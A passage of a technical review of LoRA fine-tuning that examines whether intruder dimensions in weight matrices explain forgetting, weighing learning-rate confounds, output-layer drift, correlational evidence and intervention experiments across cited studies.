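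They traced this to the curvature of the loss, measured by the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ of its matrix of second derivatives. If the loss were exactly quadratic, gradient descent would diverge at learning rates above $2/\lambda_{\max}$. At the start of training, the curvature was about 10 times higher for PiSSA than for LoRA, in line with the difference in their best learning rates. The number of intruder dimensions found at one shared rate, or at default rates not tuned for the task, can therefore reflect a poor choice of rate as much as the adapter's design.

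DoRA, which learns the lengths and directions of the weight vectors separately, produced intruder dimensions about as often as LoRA at a matched learning rate. At rank 64, Xie and Alanwar found intruders in 64% of Mistral's matrices with DoRA and 66% with LoRA, and in 1% of Qwen's with either method.

### Chained and sparse adapters

Chained LoRA methods train several adapters in turn on the same task, adding each one to the weights before starting the next. A chain of $k$ adapters of rank $r$ can produce an update of rank up to $kr$.

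Cadenhead and colleagues compared LoRA, Asymmetric LoRA and their own cheap LoRA with chained versions of each. Cheap LoRA freezes $A$ as an $r \times r$ identity matrix padded with zeros, so $B$ changes only $r$ columns of the weight matrix. Its chained version moves on to the next $r$ columns each time. They counted intruders in RoBERTa-base after fine-tuning on the grammar task, and in ViT-Base, an image classifier, after fine-tuning on each of two image datasets. In all three experiments, every chained method produced more intruders than its unchained counterpart.

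This fits the idea that each new adapter can add strong directions. It also means raising the total rank of an update doesn't necessarily spread it more evenly across directions. Restricting an update to a few columns doesn't necessarily prevent intruder dimensions either, because a column can still point in any output direction.

Intruder dimensions seem to accumulate similarly across tasks. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with LoRA on six language tasks and found more intruders on RTE, STS-B and MRPC than on the other three. They think this is probably because those three runs started from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI. All three datasets are small, so the amount of data in the final run is unlikely to explain the higher counts.

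### Base model, task and random seed

Xie and Alanwar tested more base models, again at rank 256, and still found large differences between them. Intruders appeared in 92% of the matrices in an earlier Mistral-7B and 66% in Gemma-2-9B. The share was between 3% and 9% in Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.2-3B, Falcon3-7B and Phi-4, and zero in SmolLM2-1.7B. Two more models without attention layers, Mamba2-2.7B and Falcon-Mamba-7B, both had 38%. Size doesn't explain the order, since the models with the highest and lowest shares are both smaller than Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters.

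The training task had a smaller effect. At rank 256, the share in Mistral was 91% for mathematics, 79% for code, 68% for chat and 61% for summarization. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4% or 5% for code, chat and summarization. Retraining Mamba with two more random seeds gave 45% and 44%, compared with 45% originally. The seed also had a negligible effect in RoBERTa.

Shuttleworth and colleagues report that the number of intruder dimensions in RoBERTa rose linearly with dataset size and then levelled off. Xie and Alanwar used 1000 training steps for every task, so longer training can't explain the differences between tasks in Mistral.

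### Supervised and reinforcement learning

The training loss also affects how an adapter distributes its strength across directions. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked rank-16 adapters on eight Llama and Qwen models during training on mathematics. They measured effective rank using squared singular values, which gives the strongest directions more weight than the usual definition does.

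Under reinforcement learning, the adapter's effective rank fell during training at all four learning rates (0.000005, 0.00005, 0.0005 and 0.005). Under supervised training, it fell at the lowest and highest rates, but at the two middle rates it began to rise after about 25 steps as the adapter spread its strength over more directions. The middle rates also gave the best scores among the models that benefited from supervised training.

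To find the cause, Liu's team moved from supervised training to reinforcement learning in stages. They first replaced the reference solutions with the model's own correct answers, and the adapters behaved much as before. They then subtracted the average reward for each problem from the reward for each attempt. If a model gets two of eight attempts right, this changes the weight of each correct attempt from 1 to 0.75 and of each wrong attempt from 0 to −0.25. This change alone made the effective rank fall at every learning rate, as in full reinforcement learning.

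The proposed explanation is a simplified mathematical model with two competing effects. Consistent fitting concentrates the update in a few directions, in proportion to the learning rate, while gradient noise spreads the update out, in proportion to the square of the rate. Subtracting the average cancels much of the gradient shared by attempts at the same problem and reduces the noise, so the update becomes more concentrated.

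At the same total size, a more concentrated update is more likely to cross the threshold. For a rank-16 adapter, though, concentration can make the leading direction at most four times as strong. Reinforcement learning also usually uses lower learning rates, which would reduce the number of intruder dimensions. Liu and colleagues measured the adapters, not the singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrices, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

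The optimizer may matter for the same reason. Muon, an alternative to Adam, makes all the singular values of each update nearly equal. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that this evenness also appears in the weights of LoRA adapters trained with Muon. On Llama 2-7B, LoRA with Muon also kept the weights closer to their pretrained values, in cosine distance, than LoRA with Adam did. Both effects should reduce the number of intruders, but Qu and colleagues measured task scores and forgetting, not intruders.

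### Is the contrast with full fine-tuning a learning-rate contrast?

In the RoBERTa experiments, rank-1 LoRA used a learning rate of 0.0012, 120 times the 0.00001 used for full fine-tuning. Lowering the learning rate removes intruder dimensions from LoRA, so this difference might explain why full fine-tuning has almost none.

The two learning rates aren't directly comparable, though. In full fine-tuning, Adam's first step changes each entry of the weight matrix by about $\eta$. In LoRA, it changes each entry of $B$ by about $\eta$, and the weights change by the product of that update and $A$, scaled by $\frac{\alpha}{r}$. If the entries of $A$ start at a typical size of 0.02, each weight changes by about $\frac{\alpha}{r} \times \eta \times 0.02 \times \sqrt{r}$. The table applies this formula to the recipe of Shuttleworth and colleagues.

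| Method | Learning rate | First change per weight | Intruders in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, r = 1 | 0.0012 | 0.000048 | yes |
| LoRA, r = 8 | 0.00015 | 0.000017 | yes |
| LoRA, r = 16 | 0.000075 | 0.000012 | yes |
| LoRA, r = 64 | 0.000019 | 0.000006 | few or none |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | almost none |

The 120-fold gap at rank 1 shrinks to a factor of about 5, and the 15-fold gap at rank 8 to less than 2. LoRA's steps can grow later as training changes $A$, so we can't infer much about the final size of the update from this calculation. Still, the LoRA models with intruders are the ones that started with larger steps than full fine-tuning, so we can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of step size in the RoBERTa runs.

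In Xie and Alanwar's full fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest new direction typically stayed below 1% of the threshold. If its strength grew in proportion to the learning rate, reaching the threshold would take a rate 125 to 200 times as high, so an ordinary change in the learning rate is unlikely to close the gap with LoRA for these two models. Xie and Alanwar did not run full fine-tuning on Mistral, where LoRA produced far more intruders.

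The image models are an exception to the contrast. In ViT-Base, full fine-tuning produced some of the most intruder dimensions of the methods Cadenhead and colleagues compared, whereas in RoBERTa-base it produced some of the fewest. Full fine-tuning also had the lowest test accuracy of any method on both image datasets, with 86.4% against 89.0% for LoRA on one and 98.1% against 98.7% on the other. The low accuracy could be a sign of a badly chosen learning rate, but image models may also respond differently to full fine-tuning.

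Sweeping the learning rate in full fine-tuning and counting the intruder dimensions at each rate would help distinguish these explanations. Qu and colleagues swept the rate for both full fine-tuning and LoRA on a 561-million-parameter language model, but recorded only perplexity. Because the two methods need different rates, the fairest comparison would be between runs that reach the same task loss, including some full fine-tuning runs at the highest stable rate.

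## Correlational evidence: do intruder counts predict forgetting?

Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of their comparisons, even though full fine-tuning leaves almost no intruder dimensions among the leading singular vectors. This suggests that intruder dimensions aren't the main source of forgetting. Among LoRA models, however, those with more intruders tended to forget more. The count may therefore help to rank LoRA models by how much they forget, but it can't by itself predict whether LoRA or full fine-tuning will forget more.

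### Measures of forgetting

RoBERTa has no ordinary perplexity, because it predicts hidden words from the text on both sides rather than the next word. Shuttleworth's team used a substitute called pseudo-loss. One hides each token $x_t$ of a text in turn and averages the negative log probability that the model gives to the hidden token:

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid \text{all the other tokens})$$

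They computed it on a sample of the text RoBERTa was pretrained on (web pages, news, stories and books), so a rise after fine-tuning directly measures how much the model forgot.

For LLaMA2-7B, they followed Biderman and colleagues and averaged the scores on three multiple-choice benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene), WinoGrande (resolving an ambiguous pronoun), and ARC-Challenge (answering school science questions). Guessing would score about 0.33 on average. A benchmark score changes only when the model's top-ranked answer changes, so it can miss small declines that would show up in pseudo-loss. It can also rise if the new training happens to help with one of the benchmarks.

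Shuttleworth and colleagues also report a pretraining loss for LLaMA2-7B, mainly in the experiments where they rescale intruders. Meta has not released that model's training data, so the researchers have to measure the loss on similar text.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning at equal accuracy

In the revised version of the study, RoBERTa forgot more after full fine-tuning than after LoRA on every task, although the two methods reached about the same accuracy on most of them. Where accuracy was similar, the lower forgetting with LoRA can't simply be a result of learning less.

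The evidence from LLaMA2-7B is more mixed. After instruction tuning on code, Biderman and colleagues measured an average of 0.414 on the three benchmarks for full fine-tuning and 0.509 for LoRA at rank 64. LoRA at rank 64 also learned less, but at rank 256 it matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less. On mathematics, the averages after 16 epochs were close, at 0.559 for full fine-tuning and 0.567 for LoRA at rank 256, and full fine-tuning forgot slightly less at a given GSM8K score. Higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more.

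LoRA's advantage also depends on its settings. When Shuttleworth's team raised the learning rate for RoBERTa, LoRA forgot more at similar test accuracy, and at high rates it forgot more than full fine-tuning. Fixing $\alpha$ at 8 instead of $2r$ also increased forgetting, most clearly at high ranks, where it produced far more intruders. Those runs may have used higher learning rates too, so they don't isolate the effect of $\alpha$.

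### How the claim changed between versions

The first version of the study, from October 2024, instead found a U-shaped relationship between LoRA rank and forgetting, with the least forgetting at rank 64. LoRA led to less forgetting than full fine-tuning at ranks 8 and 64, but more at ranks 1 and 768.

Shuttleworth and colleagues attributed the result at rank 1 to intruder dimensions. Intruders had mostly disappeared by rank 64, so they couldn't explain the result at rank 768. The researchers suggested instead that such a large adapter overfits the task. If so, even LoRA models can forget for reasons that an intruder count doesn't detect. The researchers conjectured that intruders do harm, but concluded only that intruders and forgetting were correlated.

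The 2025 version drops the unfavourable comparison with full fine-tuning and makes a stronger claim about LoRA, that it forgets less than full fine-tuning by default and that intruder dimensions cause much of the forgetting that remains. The causal claim is based on the rescaling experiments, which the first version didn't have.

The accuracy figures also changed slightly, so the team probably retrained the RoBERTa models. Different training settings may explain why rank 1 no longer forgets more than full fine-tuning. The 2024 result is still a useful warning that training settings can change which method forgets more.

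### The correlations among LoRA models

Shuttleworth and colleagues report a correlation of 0.971 between intruder count and forgetting in RoBERTa, and 0.59 in LLaMA2-7B. They find no significant correlation between intruder count and test accuracy. The count appears to contain information about forgetting that accuracy doesn't.

The reported significance levels imply about 15 data points for RoBERTa and 30 for LLaMA2-7B. If several of these points are checkpoints from the same run, they are not independent. Intruders grow and forgetting usually accumulates during a run, so the two would correlate across checkpoints even if neither caused the other. The RoBERTa recipe allows up to five epochs, so 15 checkpoints could come from as few as three runs. Three independent runs would fall in the same order on both measures one time in six by chance.

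The points for LLaMA2-7B are probably more independent, because Biderman and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 30 combinations of training length (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs), LoRA rank (three values) and instruction dataset (two). But a correlation of 0.59 leaves about two thirds of the variation in forgetting unexplained, and with 30 independent points the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.78. Training length could also contribute to the correlation, since longer training gives intruders more time to grow and generally increases forgetting.

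The lack of a significant correlation with test accuracy is weak evidence that none exists. With 15 points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be significant, so a moderate one could go undetected. The models being compared also have similar accuracy, which leaves little variation for intruder counts to correlate with.

The learning rate is a more serious problem than the number of points. A higher rate produces a larger update, which can both create intruders and damage the model in other ways. Xie and Alanwar retrained two rank-256 adapters at half the learning rate, and their results show how hard it is to separate the two effects. In Mistral-7B, the share of matrices with intruders fell from 91% to 27%, and the increase in perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, shrank from 4.71 to 1.12. HellaSwag accuracy was 59.0% instead of 53.4%, compared with 62.6% before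 fine-tuning.

That result is weaker evidence for the intruder account than it first appears, because halving the learning rate also reduced forgetting in Qwen2.5-7B, where few matrices had intruders to begin with. The rise in perplexity there fell from 0.35 to 0.14, a 60% reduction, compared with 76% in the model with many intruders. In absolute terms, forgetting fell much more in the model with many intruders, but a lower learning rate seems to reduce forgetting either way. Only experiments that change the intruders and leave the rest of the training alone can separate these effects.

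### Why the count can't rank the two methods

Suppose three LoRA models have 10, 50 and 200 intruders, and their loss on general text has risen by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. A line fitted to these points predicts a rise of about 0.1 for a model without intruders. If a fully fine-tuned model has no intruders and its loss has risen by 0.5, the prediction is far too low, even though the intruder count ranks the LoRA models perfectly. These numbers are invented, but the RoBERTa results follow the same pattern. LoRA models with more intruders tend to forget more, yet full fine-tuning produces fewer intruders than LoRA and more forgetting.

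Full fine-tuning must therefore cause forgetting in some way that the count doesn't measure. It may change the many weaker singular vectors, or rescale and slightly rotate the leading ones without pushing any of them below the cutoff. It may also change parts of the model that the count leaves out. The usual count covers the attention and feed-forward matrices in each layer but not the output layer, which full fine-tuning normally trains and LoRA normally doesn't.

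Intruders could still be a cause of forgetting in LoRA, since a model can forget in more than one way and LoRA's low rank may prevent more damage than its intruders cause. But the fact that LoRA has intruders and full fine-tuning doesn't is not enough to conclude that LoRA forgets more, which was roughly the conjecture in 2024.

### Does perplexity rise at the intruder threshold?

Xie and Alanwar tested the connection between intruders and forgetting without retraining. They scaled trained adapters up and down, as in their scans for intruders, and measured each resulting model's perplexity on WikiText-2. They defined the onset of forgetting as the first strength at which perplexity exceeded 1.5 times the base model's. They compared this with the median threshold, the strength by which half of the adapter's layers had acquired an intruder.

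A rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics for Llama 3.1 8B had a median threshold of 1.74. Its perplexity was 7.2 at the trained strength, 13.7 at twice that strength and 15,562 at four times. A rank-16 instruction adapter for Qwen2.5-7B had a median threshold of 3.80, and its perplexity was only 7.8 at four times its trained strength.

Across 16 adapters, the rank correlation between onset and median threshold was 0.86. Defining onset as 1.2 or 2 times the base perplexity instead made almost no difference. Onset came at 0.8 to 2.3 times the median threshold, typically 1.4 times, so most adapters acquired many intruders before perplexity rose by half.

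The correlation is weak evidence because the experiment's design produces part of it. For each adapter, Xie and Alanwar tested eight strengths between 0.5 and 3 times that adapter's own median threshold, so an adapter with a high threshold could hardly have a low onset. The median thresholds covered a 7.8-fold range. If they were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, and each onset fell at random on one of the eight strengths, the expected correlation would still be about 0.7. Better evidence is that the onsets stayed within a narrower band than the tested strengths allowed.

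The adapter's trained strength also affects both numbers. Each is a multiple of that strength, so an adapter half as strong needs twice the multiplier to produce the same effect, whether an intruder or a rise in perplexity. This would create some correlation even if intruders did no harm.

A second batch of 59 adapters weakens the rule further. Perplexity rose before the median threshold in 17 of them, and the ratio of onset to threshold ranged from 0.28 to 2.97. The table gives the lowest and highest ratios and some in between.

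| Adapter | Matrices with intruders at trained strength | Onset ÷ median threshold | Place in the tested range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, r = 16 | 26% | 0.28 | below it |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, r = 16 | 0% | 0.42 | below it |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, r = 256 | 0% | 0.50 | lower edge |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, r = 16 and 256 | 0% | 0.50 | lower edge |
| Mistral-7B, rsLoRA, r = 64 | 96% | 0.50 | lower edge |
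| Mistral-7B, learning rates 0.0004 and 0.0008 | 93% and 100% | 0.50 | lower edge |
| Llama-3.2-3B, r = 256 | 5% | 0.64 | inside |
| Mistral-7B, learning rates 0.000025 and 0.00005 | 0% and 3% | 0.65 | inside |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B, r = 256 | 38% | 2.97 | upper edge |

A ratio of 0.50 is at the lower edge of the main range of strengths, so perplexity may have risen at a lower strength. These six values are therefore upper limits, and lower true values would fit the rule even less well. The two ratios below 0.5 fall outside that range and correspond to the round strengths 0.5 and 4, which Xie and Alanwar apparently also tested.

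With the rank-16 adapter, Gemma's perplexity had already risen by half at a strength of 0.5. With the rank-256 adapter, which had intruders in 66% of its matrices, it didn't reach that point until 1.56. A stronger adapter with more intruders should not do less damage, so something other than intruders, or a measurement problem, probably affected the rank-16 result.

When the onset falls below the median threshold, up to half the layers could already have an intruder, and a few sensitive layers might be enough to raise perplexity. But the 17 cases do rule out the simpler claim that general ability doesn't decline until most layers have an intruder.

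The same data allow a cruder but more practical test of whether an adapter does serious damage at the strength people would use. Of the 53 adapters with a recorded intruder share, four had intruders in more than 90% of their matrices, and in all four perplexity had risen by at least 50% at or below the trained strength. This happened in only one of the 16 adapters with shares from 26% to 79% (Gemma again), and in none of the 33 with lower shares. A very high share therefore seems to be a warning sign. However, all four adapters above 90% are for Mistral-7B models, and the test misses forgetting that raises perplexity by less than 50%.

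### The output-layer explanation

In *A Deafening Silence* (October 2026), Han, Song and Park traced much of the forgetting in full fine-tuning to the output layer. By their account, an adapter retains old abilities largely because adapter training usually leaves that layer frozen.

The output layer has one row $w_t$ for every token in the vocabulary. The model compares its internal state $h$ with each row to get the token's probability $p_t$. The gradient of the loss with respect to a row is

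$$\begin{cases} (p_t - 1)\,h & \text{if } t \text{ is the correct next token} \\ p_t\,h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the correct token's row moves towards $h$ and every other row moves away from $h$. If a token never occurs in the new data, its row only ever moves away. Each gradient is tiny, but the gradients tend to point the same way, and because Adam rescales its steps, the row moves almost as fast as one with large gradients. If a model trains on Korean text, the rows for many English words drift, and the model gets worse at producing those words.

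To test this, Han and colleagues froze selected weights while training small models on 40 million tokens of Korean. Freezing the output-layer entries with the smallest typical gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five model settings, without reducing what the models learned. Freezing the same number of weights in the attention and feed-forward layers prevented 0.4% to 12% of it.

They then trained rank-16 adapters with the output layer either frozen, as usual, or free to change. Forgetting is the rise in loss on English and code, and learning is the fall in loss on Korean. These are the results for TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters.

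| Training | Learning rate | Forgetting | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, output layer frozen | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.321 |
| LoRA, output layer trained | 0.001 | 1.018 | 0.319 |
| Full fine-tuning, output layer frozen | 0.001 | 5.129 | −0.137 |
| Full fine-tuning, output layer frozen | 0.0001 | 0.188 | 0.438 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0001 | 0.355 | 0.446 |

Training the output layer multiplied LoRA's forgetting by 16, and by 23 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. That model's input and output layers normally share one matrix, though, and training the output layer separately means they no longer do.

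In the third row, full fine-tuning at LoRA's high learning rate wrecked the model even with the output layer frozen, so the low rank must protect the model too. The multiplier of 16 also applies only at that rate, which is ten times the one used for full fine-tuning. At the lower rate, freezing the output layer removed 47% of the forgetting from full fine-tuning. The remaining forgetting was still three times LoRA's, although LoRA had also learned less.

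The size of the effect depends on the data. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned two Pythia models on Alpaca's English instructions, which use mostly familiar vocabulary, freezing the output layer prevented less than 3% of the forgetting, while freezing the feed-forward blocks prevented 28% in one model and 40% in the other. In continued training on code, damping updates to rarely used output rows removed more than half of the forgetting in all three models tested. In continued training on mathematics, it removed between 25% and 68%.

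This could explain part of the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning in LLaMA2-7B, where Biderman and colleagues put adapters on only the attention and feed-forward matrices. It would also fit their finding that training on code causes more forgetting than training on mathematics, since more of the ordinary vocabulary is rare in code. Nobody has yet repeated their comparison with the output layer frozen in both methods.

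The output layer can't explain why full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA in the RoBERTa experiments. RoBERTa uses its embedding matrix to predict hidden words, and Shuttleworth and colleagues left that matrix untrained in both methods. The output layer also can't explain why some LoRA adapters forget more than others, since all of them leave it frozen.

The two accounts could therefore explain different results. A drifting output layer could explain why full fine-tuning forgets more when the new data lack much of the old vocabulary. Intruders, or something that increases with them, could explain why some LoRA models forget more than others.

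### Choosing a model by its intruder count

Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest using the intruder count to choose between fine-tuned models that do equally well on the task. In their tests, the models that kept the most general ability at each setting of $\alpha$ also had the fewest intruders. The check requires only the weights before and after fine-tuning, not test data. Xie and Alanwar propose a similar check for auditing other people's adapters, using the share of layers with intruders and the median threshold.

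The suggestion is reasonable for LoRA models that share a base model, dataset and rank and differ mainly in learning rate, where the correlation is strongest. But the intruder count is also least needed for these models, because one could choose the lowest learning rate that reaches the desired accuracy.

Intruder counts are less reliable for comparing models across ranks. The rank-768 models in the first version of the study would have looked safe by their counts, yet they forgot more than the rank-64 models. Comparisons across base models are harder still. At rank 256, Mamba-2.8B had intruders in about 45% of its matrices, but its perplexity didn't rise by half until the adapter reached twice its trained strength. Choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning by intruder count would usually mean picking the method that forgets more.

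Measuring the loss on a few thousand passages of general text tests forgetting directly and takes less compute than it might seem. It needs no singular value decompositions and works for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. By comparison, Xie and Alanwar's scan across strengths takes minutes per matrix on one GPU, and a seven-billion-parameter model has about 200 matrices. An intruder count is more useful as a second check, for example when the available test text may not cover the abilities that the model should keep. A LoRA model with an unusually high count for its base model and rank deserves broader testing, even if its loss on ordinary text looks fine.

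## Intervention experiments: do intruder dimensions cause forgetting?

To separate the effect of intruder dimensions from that of the learning rate, Shuttleworth and colleagues edited models after training. They weakened the intruder dimensions, changed nothing else, and measured task accuracy and pretraining loss again. The edited and unedited models come from the same run, so the learning rate can't explain a difference between them.

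### Shrinking the strongest intruder

In each weight matrix that had an intruder, they multiplied the singular value of the strongest one by a factor $\lambda$:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Here $\sigma_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the intruder's singular value, output vector and input vector in the fine-tuned matrix. Setting $\lambda = 1$ leaves the matrix unchanged, and setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the intruder. If $\sigma_i = 10$, then $\lambda = 0.7$ subtracts a rank-one matrix with singular value 3 and leaves the intruder with a singular value of 7.

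The table gives results for six RoBERTa-base models and six LLaMA2-7B models at two settings. "Accuracy" is the percentage change from the unedited fine-tuned model. "Forgetting removed" is the share of the rise in pretraining loss that the edit reversed.

| Task and rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting removed, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting removed, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, r = 1 | −0.6% | 11.0% | −8.3% | 14.5% |
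| MNLI, r = 8 | −0.2% | 14.5% | −1.9% | 23.1% |
| QQP, r = 1 | −0.4% | 28.9% | −4.4% | 35.8% |
| QQP, r = 8 | 0.0% | 33.2% | −1.6% | 50.6% |
| FEVER, r = 1 | +0.6% | 8.7% | −4.2% | 11.8% |
| FEVER, r = 8 | +1.3% | 9.7% | −1.0% | 15.3% |
| MetaMath, r = 16 | −2.7% | 28.2% | −15.0% | 46.5% |
| MetaMath, r = 64 | +0.3% | 14.2% | −5.8% | 29.1% |
| MetaMath, r = 256 | +0.5% | 15.5% | −0.1% | 33.3% |
| Magicoder, r = 16 | −0.1% | 13.2% | −1.6% | 37.5% |
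| Magicoder, r = 64 | +0.3% | 4.3% | −5.0% | 12.7% |
| Magicoder, r = 256 | −0.9% | 7.0% | −4.3% | 12.8% |

With a mild edit, a factor of 0.7, only one of the twelve models lost more than 1% of its accuracy. With a factor of 0.3, the loss ranged from 0.1% for MetaMath at rank 256 to 15.0% at rank 16. The worst result came from MNLI at rank 1 with a factor of 0.1, which reduced accuracy by 18.7% and forgetting by only 13.3%, less than the gentler edit did. Some of the small changes are probably noise. GSM8K, the test for the MetaMath models, has 1,319 problems, so sampling error alone is about 2% of a score near 63%.

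Strengthening the intruders had the opposite effect. In the RoBERTa models, raising $\lambda$ to 1.5 significantly increased forgetting and left accuracy roughly flat. So within a single trained model, the loss on general text rises and falls with the strength of the intruders, which is causal evidence that the correlations couldn't provide.

These results don't show that intruders cause most of the forgetting. The study's abstract describes LoRA's forgetting as "vastly localized" to intruder dimensions, but in 11 of the 12 models, every reported setting removed less than half of it. With the best setting for each model, the median reduction was 27%. The edit shrinks only one intruder per matrix, so at higher ranks other intruders could cause some of the remaining forgetting. At rank 1, other intruders are an unlikely explanation because the update has a single direction in each matrix, yet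 the best edits removed only 12% to 36% of the forgetting. Some of the remaining forgetting must come from matrices where the update was too weak to create an intruder.

The measurements also understate how much the edit hurts task performance, because accuracy is a coarser measure than loss. Suppose a classifier scores the right answer 3 points above the wrong one, which gives it a probability of 95%. If the edit shrinks that margin to 2.1, the probability falls to 89% and the loss on the example more than doubles, but the answer is still right. Comparing task loss with pretraining loss would be fairer.

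### Why removal doesn't restore the pretrained matrix

In the rank-1 models, forgetting was lower at 0.3 than at 0.1. This can happen because an intruder contains more than the update that created it. Its singular vectors also include part of $W_0$, so removing the intruder also removes some of the pretrained matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues mention this imperfect separation as one reason why full removal doesn't return a rank-1 model to its baseline.

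The random Gaussian matrix from the threshold theory, where $\sigma = t + 1/t$ and each new singular vector has a squared cosine of $1 - 1/t^2$ with the matching direction of the update, shows how large the effect can be. After the edit, the squared distance from the pretrained matrix (the sum of the squared differences between entries) is

$$t^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\sigma^2 - 2(1-\lambda)\,\sigma t\left(1 - \frac{1}{t^2}\right)$$

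| λ | Distance from $W_0$, t = 1.5 | Distance from $W_0$, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no edit) | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.26 | 2.16 |
| 0.3 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| 0 (removal) | 1.83 | 1.53 |

Removing an intruder only modestly above the critical strength leaves the weights further from $W_0$ than before. Partial shrinking works better in both columns. This analysis assumes Gaussian matrices, which real ones aren't, and measures distance rather than forgetting, but the same overshoot could explain why the rank-1 models forgot more at 0.1 than at 0.3.

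### The missing control

For comparison, Shuttleworth and colleagues also shrank a neighbour of each intruder, a singular vector that has a similar singular value but matches a pretrained singular vector. Forgetting rose sharply, and accuracy fell faster than when they shrank the intruder. This rules out the possibility that shrinking any strong component lowers the loss.

This comparison doesn't show that intruders are worse than the rest of the update. Shrinking the neighbour damages $W_0$ and moves the weights away from the pretrained model, while shrinking an intruder mostly undoes fine-tuning and, if it isn't overdone, moves them back. So even if intruders were no more harmful than any other part of the update, one would expect shrinking the neighbour to raise the pretraining loss and shrinking an intruder to lower it.

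A standard approximation gives a sense of how much improvement to expect from moving back. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) expands the loss around the pretrained weights $w$:

$$\ell(w + \Delta w) \approx \ell(w) + \nabla \ell(w)\cdot\Delta w + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^\top \nabla^2 \ell(w)\,\Delta w$$

For text that the pretrained model already handles about as well as it can, the gradient is close to zero, so the last term dominates. That term grows with the square of the update, so multiplying the whole update by 0.82 would remove 1 − 0.82², or about 33%, of the forgetting. This is as much as the best-known intruder edit removed on QQP, even though the scaling does not target intruders.

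Shuttleworth and colleagues do not compare forgetting against a matched control, such as removing the same amount from the rest of the update or shrinking the whole update until task performance falls equally. A training result hints that targeting intruder dimensions might have little advantage over such controls. When Xie and Alanwar trained weaker adapters for Mistral, a uniform reduction did about as well as one aimed at the layers most at risk.

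*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), which examines how OLMo 2 1B loses old facts while learning new ones, comes closer to the right design. Its edit removes the leading singular direction of the update from each of the 112 attention and feed-forward matrices, which typically reduces the update's squared size by about 15%. The control subtracts a random rank-one matrix of the same size as the removed component. But a random matrix is almost perpendicular to the update, so subtracting it increases the squared distance from the pretrained weights by about 15%, while the edit reduces that distance. The control would need to remove the same 15% from elsewhere in the update.

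### Amplifying layers above and below the threshold

Xie and Alanwar did match the size of their edits, though they strengthened updates instead of shrinking them. They split an adapter's layers into those predicted to be above the critical strength and those predicted to be below it. They then amplified each group separately, adding the same total size each time, and measured perplexity on WikiText-2.

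On Mistral-7B with a rank-256 adapter, amplifying the layers above the threshold raised perplexity from the base model's 4.9 to 9,340, while amplifying the layers below it raised perplexity to 39. The gap was much smaller on Qwen2.5-7B, where the increases were 4.20 and 2.69 respectively, a ratio of 1.56, and on Llama 3.1 8B, where the ratio was about 1.5.

The Mistral result is much weaker evidence than it looks. At twice the trained strength, 221 of Mistral-7B's 224 adapted matrices (seven in each of 32 layers) were above the threshold, leaving only three below it. Amplifying the 221 is nearly the same as doubling the whole adapter, which gave almost the same perplexity, 9,092. To match the total size of that change with the other three matrices, each would need roughly nine times as much added strength as one of the 221, if the updates were initially similar in size. So the experiment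 compares moderate damage throughout the network with severe damage in three places, and those three matrices may well have crossed their own thresholds. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge such crossings and interpret the ratio as a lower bound because of them. But such crossings also mean that the experiment no longer compares layers above the threshold with layers below it.

Perplexity also exaggerates the gap because it is the exponential of the loss. The loss increased by about 7.6 and 2.1, a ratio of 3.6 rather than 240.

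The Qwen comparison is fairer, with 143 matrices on one side and 53 on the other. It supports a modest version of the claim, that strength added above the threshold does somewhat more harm than the same strength added below it. Even this result comes from an adapter at four times its trained strength, far beyond normal use. The experiment also amplified each layer's whole update, so the extra harm could come from the intruder, from other directions in the same layer, or from those layers being more sensitive.

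### Discarding the weak part of a full update

Full fine-tuning also causes forgetting, even though it produces almost no leading intruder dimensions to shrink. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) tried the opposite edit on fully fine-tuned models, keeping the strongest directions of the update and discarding the many weak ones.

The DG-Hard method treats the weight update $\Delta W$ as a few useful directions plus random noise. The singular values of a pure noise matrix have a sharp upper edge, so any singular value well above that edge is probably signal. DG-Hard computes the singular value decomposition of $\Delta W$, sets every singular value below a cutoff to zero, and adds the result to $W_0$. For a square matrix, the cutoff is 2.858 times the median singular value. In one feed-forward matrix of Llama-3.2-3B, 30 of the 3,072 singular values were above the cutoff. The method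 needs no data or further training.

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested every model on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. DG-Hard recovered 81% of the losses on average, and kept 73% of the incidental gains and 97% of the score on the training task.

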